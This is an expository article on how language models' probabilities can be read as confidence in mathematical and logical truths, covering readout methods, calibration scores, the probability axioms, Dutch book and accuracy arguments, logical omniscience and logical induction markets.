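# How language models represent certainty about logical and mathematical truths

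## Propositions, credences and the probabilities a model produces

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by computing probabilities. Researchers measure a model's confidence in its answers using these probabilities and the percentages it writes when someone asks how sure it is. For most questions, nobody can say exactly how confident a model should be. But logical and mathematical truths such as "it is raining or it is not" and "2 + 2 = 4" could not have been false, and standard probability theory assigns each of them a probability of exactly 1. This gives researchers a fixed standard for a model's confidence in these statements, although a reasoner with limited time may have a good excuse for not meeting it.

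### Truth, necessity and confidence

Philosophers separate how a statement is true from how anyone comes to know it. A teaching handout from the University of Washington defines a necessary truth as one that holds in every possible world, and a contingent truth as one that could have been false. "Paris is the capital of France" is contingent, since the French might have chosen another city. "Seven is prime" is necessary, and so is any tautology, a statement true by its logical form alone, such as "A or not A".

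A necessary truth need not be obvious. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued this using Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In deRosset's (2011) account of the argument, the conjecture is necessarily true if it is true at all and necessarily false otherwise, but it is not obvious that anyone can find out which. Someone who thinks the conjecture is 90% likely to be true is unsure because of the limits of what they have worked out, not because they think arithmetic could have been different.

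Mathematicians have held different degrees of confidence in the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, although its truth does not depend on what they believe. The hypothesis is that all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function (inputs at which the function equals zero) lie on a single line. The function's behaviour is tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Ivić, in *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that Riemann wrote in 1859 only that the hypothesis was "very likely", and that according to mathematical folklore J. E. Littlewood and Pál Turán thought it false. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) responds to every published argument for doubt, but also mentions the view that one should neither believe nor disbelieve the hypothesis while there is no known route to a proof.

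Meanwhile, mathematicians computed more than twelve trillion zeros and found every one on the line. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, asked whether this made the hypothesis 99.9999999999% proved, and replied, "Of course not." There is good reason for such caution in number theory. Gauss noticed that the count of primes up to x stays below a certain smooth estimate, and Ivić notes that this holds for every x at which anyone has computed both. But Littlewood proved that the count exceeds the estimate at some arbitrarily large values of x, and a later result puts at least one such value below 6.69 × 10³⁷⁰.

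On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on it, which finished without errors on 21 November. That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These events gave well-informed people reason to be more confident in the hypothesis, though its truth had not changed since it was proposed in 1859.

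Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. A proposition is what a sentence states, so sentences with different wording can express the same one. Credences run from 0 to 1. On the usual reading, a person with a credence of 0.8 in a proposition would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise.

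### The probability axioms

To apply probability theory to propositions, one can treat each proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true, and write Ω for the set of all possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the three axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933:

- No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- The set of all possibilities has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1.
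- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities: P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A ∩ B = ∅.

Credences that obey these axioms are coherent. One consequence, negation complementarity, takes two steps to derive. A proposition and its negation are never true together, so by the third axiom their probabilities add. Between them they cover every possibility, so by the second axiom the total is 1:

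P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a simple example of a system breaking the rule. Asked about a single case, the system assigns 0.7 to the claim being supported and 0.6 to its being unsupported, which adds up to 1.3. Two further consequences matter for logic and mathematics. Logically equivalent statements are true in exactly the same cases, so they correspond to the same set and have the same probability. A necessary truth holds throughout Ω, so it has probability 1, which is why probability theory requires certainty about theorems.

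Negation complementarity is a much weaker requirement than giving every mathematical truth a credence of 1. For example, it is a theorem of arithmetic that 8,191 is prime, since it isn't divisible by any prime up to 89, the largest prime below its square root. Someone who gives 0.6 to "8,191 is prime" and 0.4 to "8,191 is not prime" satisfies negation complementarity, because the two credences sum to 1. But if Ω contains only what is mathematically possible, the credences should be 1 and 0.

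### From next tokens to a figure for a proposition

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, rather than for propositions such as "8,191 is prime". As Keeling and Street explain, the input is a sequence of tokens. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Each probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To produce text, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

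A language model's next-token probabilities are probabilities about text. Suppose the input is "The number 8,191 is" and the token "prime" gets 0.3. The rest may have gone to "a", "the" or "equal", which could all continue the sentence truthfully, so the 0.3 doesn't show that the model doubts 8,191 is prime. Getting from next-token probabilities to a probability for a proposition takes a further procedure, called a readout. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts readouts into token-level, self-verbalized and consistency-level methods. An invented model and the theorem that 8,191 is prime can illustrate all three.

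For the token-level readout, the experimenter asks "Is 8,191 prime? Answer yes or no" and inspects the distribution over the next token. Suppose "Yes" and "yes" together have probability 0.54, "No" and "no" have 0.18, and the remaining 0.28 lies on openings such as "Let" or "The". The experimenter discards the 0.28 and rescales the probability of yes to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. Li and colleagues used this procedure on the open model Qwen3.8-27B and recorded the total probability on the answer words before rescaling. The median was 0.968, so they usually discarded little. When that total is small, the rescaled figure is based on only a small part of the distribution.

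The self-verbalized readout is a number that the model writes. The experimenter asks for the probability that 8,191 is prime, and the model outputs "0.95". Because the model samples the tokens in that number, it might write 0.85 on another run. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a cross between this method and the token-level one. The experimenter fixes the text up to "0.", assigns each of the ten possible next digits the midpoint of its range, and averages these midpoints, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the digit 9 has probability 0.8 and the digit 8 has probability 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93.

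For the consistency-level readout, the experimenter asks the question 20 times, this time letting the model work through trial divisions before it answers, and 17 of the 20 runs end in "prime", a share of 0.85. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the score as the proportion of samples that match the most frequent answer, so 6 matching samples out of 10 give 0.6. The score therefore measures confidence in whichever answer the model gives most often. If 17 runs had ended in "not prime", the score would still have been 0.85, but the share for the theorem that the number is prime would have been 0.15.

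One model and one theorem have now yielded 0.75, 0.95 and 0.85, and none of the three is a misreading. The yes/no probability reflects the state of the network before it has written any working. The sampled share includes the working, with whatever slips occur in it. (If the model had to answer in one word, and the software sampled from the unaltered distribution, the share of "yes" among the yes/no answers would settle near 0.75 as the runs accumulated. If the software always picked the likeliest token, every run would agree and the share would be 1, however close the contest.)

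The number a model states also depends on its habits of writing percentages. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities and got only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70.1% of the answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This saturation makes a stated 0.95 for a theorem hard to interpret, because the model might have given a falsehood the same number.

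Measurements have found large disagreements of this kind. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and varied only the text before each answer. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Part of the rise occurred because an answer tends to score well in the setting that generated it.

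Readouts can also break the axioms in different ways. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two yes/no probabilities had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average and tended to fall short of it. For the two stated probabilities, the average difference was 0.122, and the sum tended to exceed 1. The labels concerned contingent matters, such as whether one sentence follows from another as people ordinarily read them, so these figures may not hold for theorems. They do show that a finding about "the model's probability" is incomplete unless it specifies the readout. Whether any readout captures a real credence is a separate philosophical question.

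### Scoring confidence against the truth

Researchers mostly judge a readout by comparing it with the correct answers over many questions. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the propositions are true. In Keeling and Street's example, 80% of the propositions that receive a probability of 80% are true. Three numerical scores are also commonly used.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
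|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether statements given probability p are true in a share p of cases | Of 50 statements given 0.8, 40 are true: calibrated at that level |
| Brier score | The mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false); lower is better | 0.9 on a truth and 0.9 on a falsehood: (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The gap between average confidence and accuracy within each confidence band, averaged over bands by size; lower is better | 60 answers at 0.95 with 51 right (gap 0.10), 40 at 0.65 with 26 right (gap 0): 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
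| AUROC | The chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3: 3 of 4 pairs in order, 0.75 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every confidence by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. Conversely, a model can do well on ECE without telling truths from falsehoods at all.

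The choice of readout affects all of these scores. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for the stated probabilities. A researcher who had tried only one of the two prompts would have found a clear difference between the token score and the stated probabilities, but the prompt would have determined which appeared better.

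A more basic limitation for necessary truths is that a model can be perfectly calibrated and satisfy negation complementarity without distinguishing theorems from their negations. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of 100 theorems and their 100 negations. Half the statements are true, so its ECE is 0, and the probabilities for each theorem and its negation sum to 1. Its AUROC of 0.5 and Brier score of 0.25 show that it cannot tell which statements are the theorems. Good calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Calibration is an average over many cases, and Li and colleagues stress that a well-calibrated system can still give contradictory answers to related questions about a single case.

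There are therefore two separate questions. The first is whether language models are nearly certain of necessary truths, giving a probability close to 1 for "8,191 is prime" and close to 0 for a false claim of the same kind. The second is whether their confidence stays consistent when the logical form changes, such as when the same theorem is stated as "it is not the case that 8,191 is not prime", or when the question is about its negation.

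## Why probability theory demands certainty about every theorem

Standard probability theory requires a person to assign a credence of 1 to the claim that 8,191 is prime, even if they have never tried dividing it by anything and have no obvious reason to be certain. This requirement follows from the axioms in a few steps. Most of the dispute is about whether a reasoner who cannot finish every calculation does anything wrong by having a lower credence.

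### From the axioms to the theorems

Kolmogorov's axioms apply to sets of possibilities, but philosophers often rewrite them for sentences. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the second axiom as the rule that every tautology has probability 1. Certainty about "A or not A" is then part of the axiom, rather than a consequence of P(Ω) = 1 as it is in the version for sets.

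For sentences, the rule that equivalent statements have equal probability needs a short proof. Suppose A and B are true in exactly the same cases. Then exactly one of A and not-B is true in every case, so P(A) + P(not-B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B).

Now suppose only that A entails B, meaning that B is true whenever A is. B can be true with A or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

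P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not-A) ≥ P(A).

A statement is therefore never more probable than anything it entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls this rule "No Drop". In its example, nobody should be more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

No Drop is much more demanding in mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it could not have been false, so there is no case in which 1 + 1 = 2 and the claim is false. In that sense, "1 + 1 = 2" entails the claim, and a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

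This example assumes that Ω contains only what is mathematically possible. The sentence axioms above do not by themselves require certainty in "1 + 1 = 2", because it is not a tautology. Its logical form alone doesn't fix what "1", "+" and "2" mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books, some authors strengthen the second axiom to cover all logical truths, or even all necessary truths. Only the version for necessary truths directly covers arithmetic.

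An alternative is to give probability 1 to each axiom in a set of axioms for arithmetic, such as Peano's. Any proof of a theorem uses finitely many of them. Each has probability 0 of being false, so the probability that at least one is false is also 0, and their conjunction has probability 1. The conjunction entails the theorem, so by No Drop the theorem must have probability 1 too.

Starting from Peano's axioms gives certainty about theorems but not about every arithmetical truth, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every such list of axioms leaves some truths unproved. A condition due to Haim Gaifman extends certainty to those truths. As *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) explains, the condition sets the probability of a universally quantified sentence equal to the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances. If Goldbach's conjecture is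 true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1. The limit is then 1, and the conjecture gets probability 1 whether or not anyone could ever prove it. Not everyone accepts rules about infinite limits of this kind. The same paper mentions the objection to countable additivity (the addition rule extended to infinitely many propositions) that real experience is always finite.

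### What goes wrong for someone who breaks the axioms

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms with an argument about betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if the statement is true. A bookmaker sells this person half a ticket on each for $0.35 + $0.30 = $0.65. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays out, and it pays $0.50, so the person loses $0.15 whether or not A is true.

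A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. When the two credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the tickets instead of selling them. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 would sell both tickets for a total of $0.90 and then owe $1. De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against every incoherent set of credences and against no coherent one. For a theorem, a single bet is enough. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in "8,191 is prime" would sell a ticket on it for $0.60 and be certain to pay out $1.

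In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen addresses the objection that people can refuse to bet, and that losing money isn't a defect in anyone's beliefs. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, even when no money is involved. Christensen suggests that someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" falls short in much the same way. If so, the guaranteed loss is a symptom of a conflict already present in their credences.

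In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce offered a defence that uses the distance between credences and the truth instead of bets. One measure of that distance is the Brier penalty, calculated here as a sum of squared gaps instead of an average. The table compares the credences from the betting example with a coherent pair in which each credence is 0.15 lower.

| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
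|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth by 0.045 in both cases, so the person can tell that it is more accurate without knowing anything about A, a relation called accuracy dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the current form of the theorem, which covers every penalty that is continuous and strictly proper. Strictly proper means that the expected penalty, calculated from any coherent set of credences, is lower for that set than for any alternative. Under any penalty that meets both conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

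The dominance argument depends on how one measures accuracy. Ben Levinstein points out that some propositions matter more in some worlds than in others. For example, a stranger's well-being matters much more to someone in worlds where the two meet and fall in love than in worlds where they never do. Penalties weighted to reflect this are no longer strictly proper, and the argument fails.

Necessary truths raise a more basic difficulty. A theorem is true in every possibility, so a credence of 1 always has a penalty of 0 and any other credence does worse. This is correct, but it only shows that the right answer is more accurate than an unsure one, which doesn't help someone who doesn't yet have the right answer. The betting argument has the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact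 that the other person doesn't. Only a logically omniscient person would be immune to every such bookmaker.

### Reasoners who have not finished the calculation

The problem also arises for knowledge. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka modelled what a person knows as whatever is true in every possible world compatible with that person's information. Tautologies are true in all of these worlds, so everyone knows every tautology. If the axioms of a theory are true in all of them, so are the theorems. On this model, anyone who knows Peano's axioms knows that 8,191 is prime, even without doing any division.

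L. J. Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, raised a practical version of the problem in 1967. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. A credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits looks much more sensible, but it is incoherent if Ω contains only mathematical possibilities, because nine of the ten are impossible and the remaining one is necessary.

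*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) argues that assuming logical omniscience also distorts the theory's account of learning from observation. Einstein supported his gravitational field equations in 1915 by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. Bayesians measure the support that evidence E gives a theory T by comparing P(T given E) with P(T), and the two are equal when P(E) = 1. By this measure, the anomaly should have given Einstein no extra confidence in his equations, which is absurd.

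Garber argued that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it logically entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as the theory was formulated, and so could not have discovered it later. Garber also thought that probability theory treats mathematical and empirical ignorance differently for no good reason. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

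### How hard coherence is to check

Careful checking can take too long to make a reasoner coherent. In propositional logic, which handles only words such as "and", "or" and "not", a truth table shows whether a formula is a tautology. The table has a row for every combination of truth values, so a formula with n basic statements needs 2ⁿ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 13 days for 50 statements and about 40 trillion years for 100.

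Better methods avoid most of the table in many cases, but probably not in all. If a person's only credence is 1 in some complicated formula F, that credence is coherent exactly when at least one row of the table makes F true. A fast general test for coherence would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, so checking coherence is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no method is fast for every formula.

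Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm, however much time it has, can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem. For any program, there is a sentence of arithmetic stating that the program eventually stops. If the program stops, a record of its run gives a proof of the sentence. If it never stops, the sentence is false, and sound axioms don't prove it. We could therefore use a procedure for deciding which sentences are theorems to determine which programs stop, but Turing proved that no procedure can do that. We can still list theorems forever by generating proofs, but a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never.

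No program can compute a coherent probability for every sentence of arithmetic while giving Peano's axioms probability 1, even if it doesn't have to know which sentences are true. With such a program, one could go through the sentences in order, accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable together with everything accepted so far. This would produce a computable, consistent set of sentences that included Peano's axioms and settled every question in arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem shows that no such set exists.

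### Whether the ideal binds limited thinkers

Some philosophers accept all of this and keep the requirement. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that ordinary judgments of rationality are consistent with the requirement and even help justify it. Sinan Dogramaci gives one argument for it in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. If rationality requires a person to take any simple logical step, then a fully rational person must take all of them, and so arrives at every logical truth.

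The argument's weak point is the move from each step to all of them. Working out a remote digit of π can take millions of simple steps. A person might be at fault for refusing one obvious inference, but it's hard to see what is wrong with not having made millions of them. A defender can answer that an ideal is a standard for evaluating credences, even if nobody can meet it. That seems right, but the ideal alone gives little guidance to people who fall short of it. Suppose one person gives 0.1 to each possible value of Savage's digit, and another is certain on a hunch that it is 7. Neither has worked out the answer. The cautious person has a Brier penalty of 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 whatever the digit is. The other has a penalty of 0 if the hunch is right and 2 if it is wrong, which averages 1.8 if such hunches are right one time in ten. The cautious credences are clearly better, but the demand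 for omniscience alone doesn't explain why.

Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, also from 1967, changes the set of possibilities. A possibility counts for a person until they have ruled it out by observation or reasoning. A Dutch book then shows that someone is irrational only if the bets lose in every possibility still open to them. Someone who has not computed the digit of π has ten possibilities open and can coherently assign 0.1 to each. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still win their money, but only in the way that someone who already knew the result of a horse race could. The same change works for the accuracy argument, which compares credences across the same set of possibilities.

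Hacking's norm becomes stricter as a person learns. Take three statements, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". For a person who hasn't noticed this, all eight combinations of truth values are open, and the norm permits any credences, including 0.8 in A and 0.3 in C. Once the person notices, only four combinations remain, and the credence in C must be at least as high as the credence in either A or B alone, and no higher than the sum of the two. If the person then learns that A and B are incompatible, the credence in C must equal that sum.

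Dogramaci objects that a norm like this may be empty, since for any proposition, somebody may be unable to rule out that it is false. But a logic teacher who has verified a formula by truth table has ruled out every case in which it is false, so she is at fault if she still gives it a probability of 0.5. I think the more serious gap concerns the possibilities a person hasn't ruled out.

Hacking's norm permits a person to assign a probability of 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others, even with no reason to favour 7. Garrabrant and colleagues note that relaxing the axioms until someone proves an implication leaves open how to assign probabilities before then. They propose logical induction to address this.

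Garber proposed treating "T entails E" as a further statement with its own credence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Einstein gave his theory a credence of 0.2, and gave the entailment 0.6 if the theory was true and 0.2 if it was false. On discovering the entailment, he should raise his credence in the theory to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43, so old evidence can now make a difference. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, replies that such approaches cannot solve the problem and that classical Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

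Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that some proposals merely replace logical omniscience with a different logical idealization. For example, Garber's reasoner can be unsure about entailments but must still be certain of every truth-table tautology, and checking those is already intractable.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) divides a single state of mind into several credence functions, each for a different kind of choice, and requires only local coherence. This fits a common kind of lapse, in which someone might guess that 91 is prime when asked directly but answer "91" at once when asked for 7 × 13.

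Another approach changes the logic so that equivalent statements can be treated differently. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker about William III of England. The king could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but not whether it could avoid a nuclear one, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. Yet "England can avoid war" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war, and either it can avoid nuclear war or it cannot". In their system, each statement has a topic as well as a set of possible worlds where it is true, and a person can be ignorant of a statement by not grasping its topic.

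This works for William III, but not for a student who is halfway through the truth table for "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The student fully understands p and q, and the formula is true in every world, so the system cannot represent the student as ignorant of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains some other cases as ignorance about words. For example, a person may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not that "warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit" means the same thing. This explanation doesn't cover Savage's bettor, who can understand every word of the question and still not know the digit.

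Hacking's position fits Savage's case better than the others do, and it is compatible with the ideal, since one can hold that a credence of 1 in the correct digit would be best without criticizing anyone for having 0.1. It is unclear whether either norm applies to a language model, which may not have credences at all.

### Probability 1 for 2 + 2 = 4

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, rejects certainty even for simple arithmetic. In *Infinite Certainty*, he accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but denies that anyone is entitled to complete confidence in it, because he could have hallucinated or misremembered all his evidence for it. He also argues that being 99.99% confident implies being able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks this may be possible for statements like "2 + 2 = 4" but not for ones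 like "53 is a prime number". Testing 99.9999% confidence would take a million statements, or about a year of talking for 16 hours a day.

Yudkowsky also quotes Rafal Smigrodski's point that nobody can undo a probability of 1. By the axioms, if P(A) = 1, then P(not-A and E) = 0 for any evidence E, so P(A given E) is still 1. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found a gap in it in 1890. The theorem turned out to be true, but mathematicians should have become less confident in it when they learned of the gap, and those who had assigned it probability 1 could not have done so. Hacking's norm has trouble with this case too, because learning in his account only removes possibilities, and a person who discovers a mistake needs to restore some.

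A reader replied in the comments on *Infinite Certainty* that probability theory itself depends on the law of non-contradiction, so it makes no sense to use probability to question basic logic. This is partly persuasive for that law, because it's unclear what a credence of 0.99 in "not both A and not-A" could mean within a theory that assumes the law at every step. But people can rely on a rule without being certain of it, just as they rely on calculators they know might be faulty. Smigrodski makes a similar point about the concepts behind Bayes's rule. The reply also doesn't apply to "53 is prime", which nobody needs to assume to reason about probabilities.

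The axioms create a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, who wants to give "2 + 2 = 4" and "53 is prime" different probabilities. Both are true in every mathematically possible case, so they are equivalent and must have the same probability. He could keep both at 1 and doubt only a contingent claim, such as "I checked this correctly". But a person who suspects an error in the check will also hesitate to bet heavily on the theorem, so the doubt isn't limited to the contingent claim. The alternative is to let Ω, the set of possible cases, include some in which 53 is not prime, as Hacking does, and give up the demand for certainty about every theorem.

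Garrabrant and colleagues list a condition that falls between these views. It requires a reasoner to avoid probabilities at or near 0 and 1 in mathematics unless a proof supports them. This permits certainty that 2 + 2 = 4 if the reasoner can trust the proof.

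## Probabilities for a reasoner with limited computation

A theory of logical uncertainty should assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not had time to prove or disprove. It has to be more permissive than full coherence but stricter than Hacking's norm, under which a person may assign a probability of 0.91 to one value of an uncomputed digit of π for no reason.

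### The first digit of a number too large to compute

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed a minimum standard for such a theory, based on a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. The first two numbers are 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Probably no one will ever know its first digit, and the numbers after it are far larger.

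The probability that one of these numbers begins with a 1 is higher than one in nine, because many mathematical sequences follow Benford's law. Under this law, the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for the digit 1 and 0.046 for the digit 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Multiplying by 3 adds about 0.477 to the logarithm, and because log₁₀ 3 is irrational, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the first 20 powers, from 3 to 3²⁰, six begin with a 1.

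The numbers in the test are a very sparse selection from the powers of 3, and the paper only conjectures that they also follow Benford's law. Still, log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, is the best quick estimate of the probability that one of them begins with a 1. A method passes the Benford test if it works within a set time limit for each sentence and its probabilities for "the nth number begins with a 1" approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

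The right frequency is not enough to make 0.301 reasonable. If every second number in the sequence began with a 1, a reasoner who could see this should give those numbers a probability of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that, to any fast program, the truth values look like flips of a biased coin. To state this precisely, they let a program k bits long pick out part of the sequence within the time limit. Among the first m sentences it picks, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

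c · k · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c that is the same for every program. The flips of a real coin with bias p would satisfy this condition with probability 1. The paper's name for a sequence that satisfies it is an irreducible pattern.

A program could pass the Benford test by storing the number 0.301. The generalized test prevents this by requiring the right probability on every irreducible pattern, and the 2015 paper gives an algorithm that passes. The algorithm uses short programs to sort sentences into classes. It counts how many of the sentences already decided in each class are true, and chooses the probability that best fits these counts, with a penalty for classes that need a long program to describe. The paper left open whether any method could pass the generalized test and also settle on coherent probabilities.

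### Earlier schemes

A simple program can eventually be right about every theorem by giving every sentence a probability of 0, listing proofs one after another, and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. Its probabilities are useless as a guide to unproved statements. A reasoner could also give probability 1 to both "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" until the program finishes, and only then correct the mistake. A good theory has to rule out such contradictory probabilities even before the answer is known.

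In 1950, I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 2012, Abram Demski described a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, though they may take a long time to become reasonable. Marcus Hutter and colleagues found probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition, which makes a reasoner certain of a universal claim once it has seen all the instances. But Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate those probabilities.

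### A market in mathematical statements

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and ask whether anyone could make unlimited money by trading at those prices. Their 2017 paper is a shorter account of this work.

The market gets its settled facts from a slow process that outputs theorems over time and never retracts one. For example, by day n it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of $0.75 represents a probability of 0.75. Dividing time into days distinguishes what the reasoner has worked out from what it could still work out. Similarly, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but have to count the ones in a sum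 of seventeen of them to tell whether it is even.

A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and issues orders to buy or sell shares. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change continuously as the prices change. This second restriction deals with sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". Buying that sentence is profitable when its price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and selling it is profitable at any other price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore trade at every price, whereas one whose orders change continuously must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

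On a given day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems emitted so far true. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

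Suppose the market prices "8,191 is prime" at $0.60 every day, forever, and the process outputs the theorem on day 10. A simple trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Shares held | Value if 8,191 is not prime | Value if 8,191 is prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 9 | 9 | −$5.40 | $3.60 |
| 10 | 10 | No longer possible | $4.00 |
| 100 | 100 | No longer possible | $40.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | No longer possible | $400.00 |

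The trader never risks more than $5.40, and from day 10 it gains 40 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market. If the price had risen to $1 on day 11 and stayed there, the trader would have made only $4. A market can lose any finite amount in this way and still be a logical inductor.

This answers Eells's complaint that a bookmaker can beat anyone just by knowing a logical fact they don't. A trader with a remote digit of π written into its code can buy the right sentence at a low price, but only until the process settles the digit and the price rises. To make unlimited money, the trader would need an endless supply of such facts, which an efficient program may be unable to produce.

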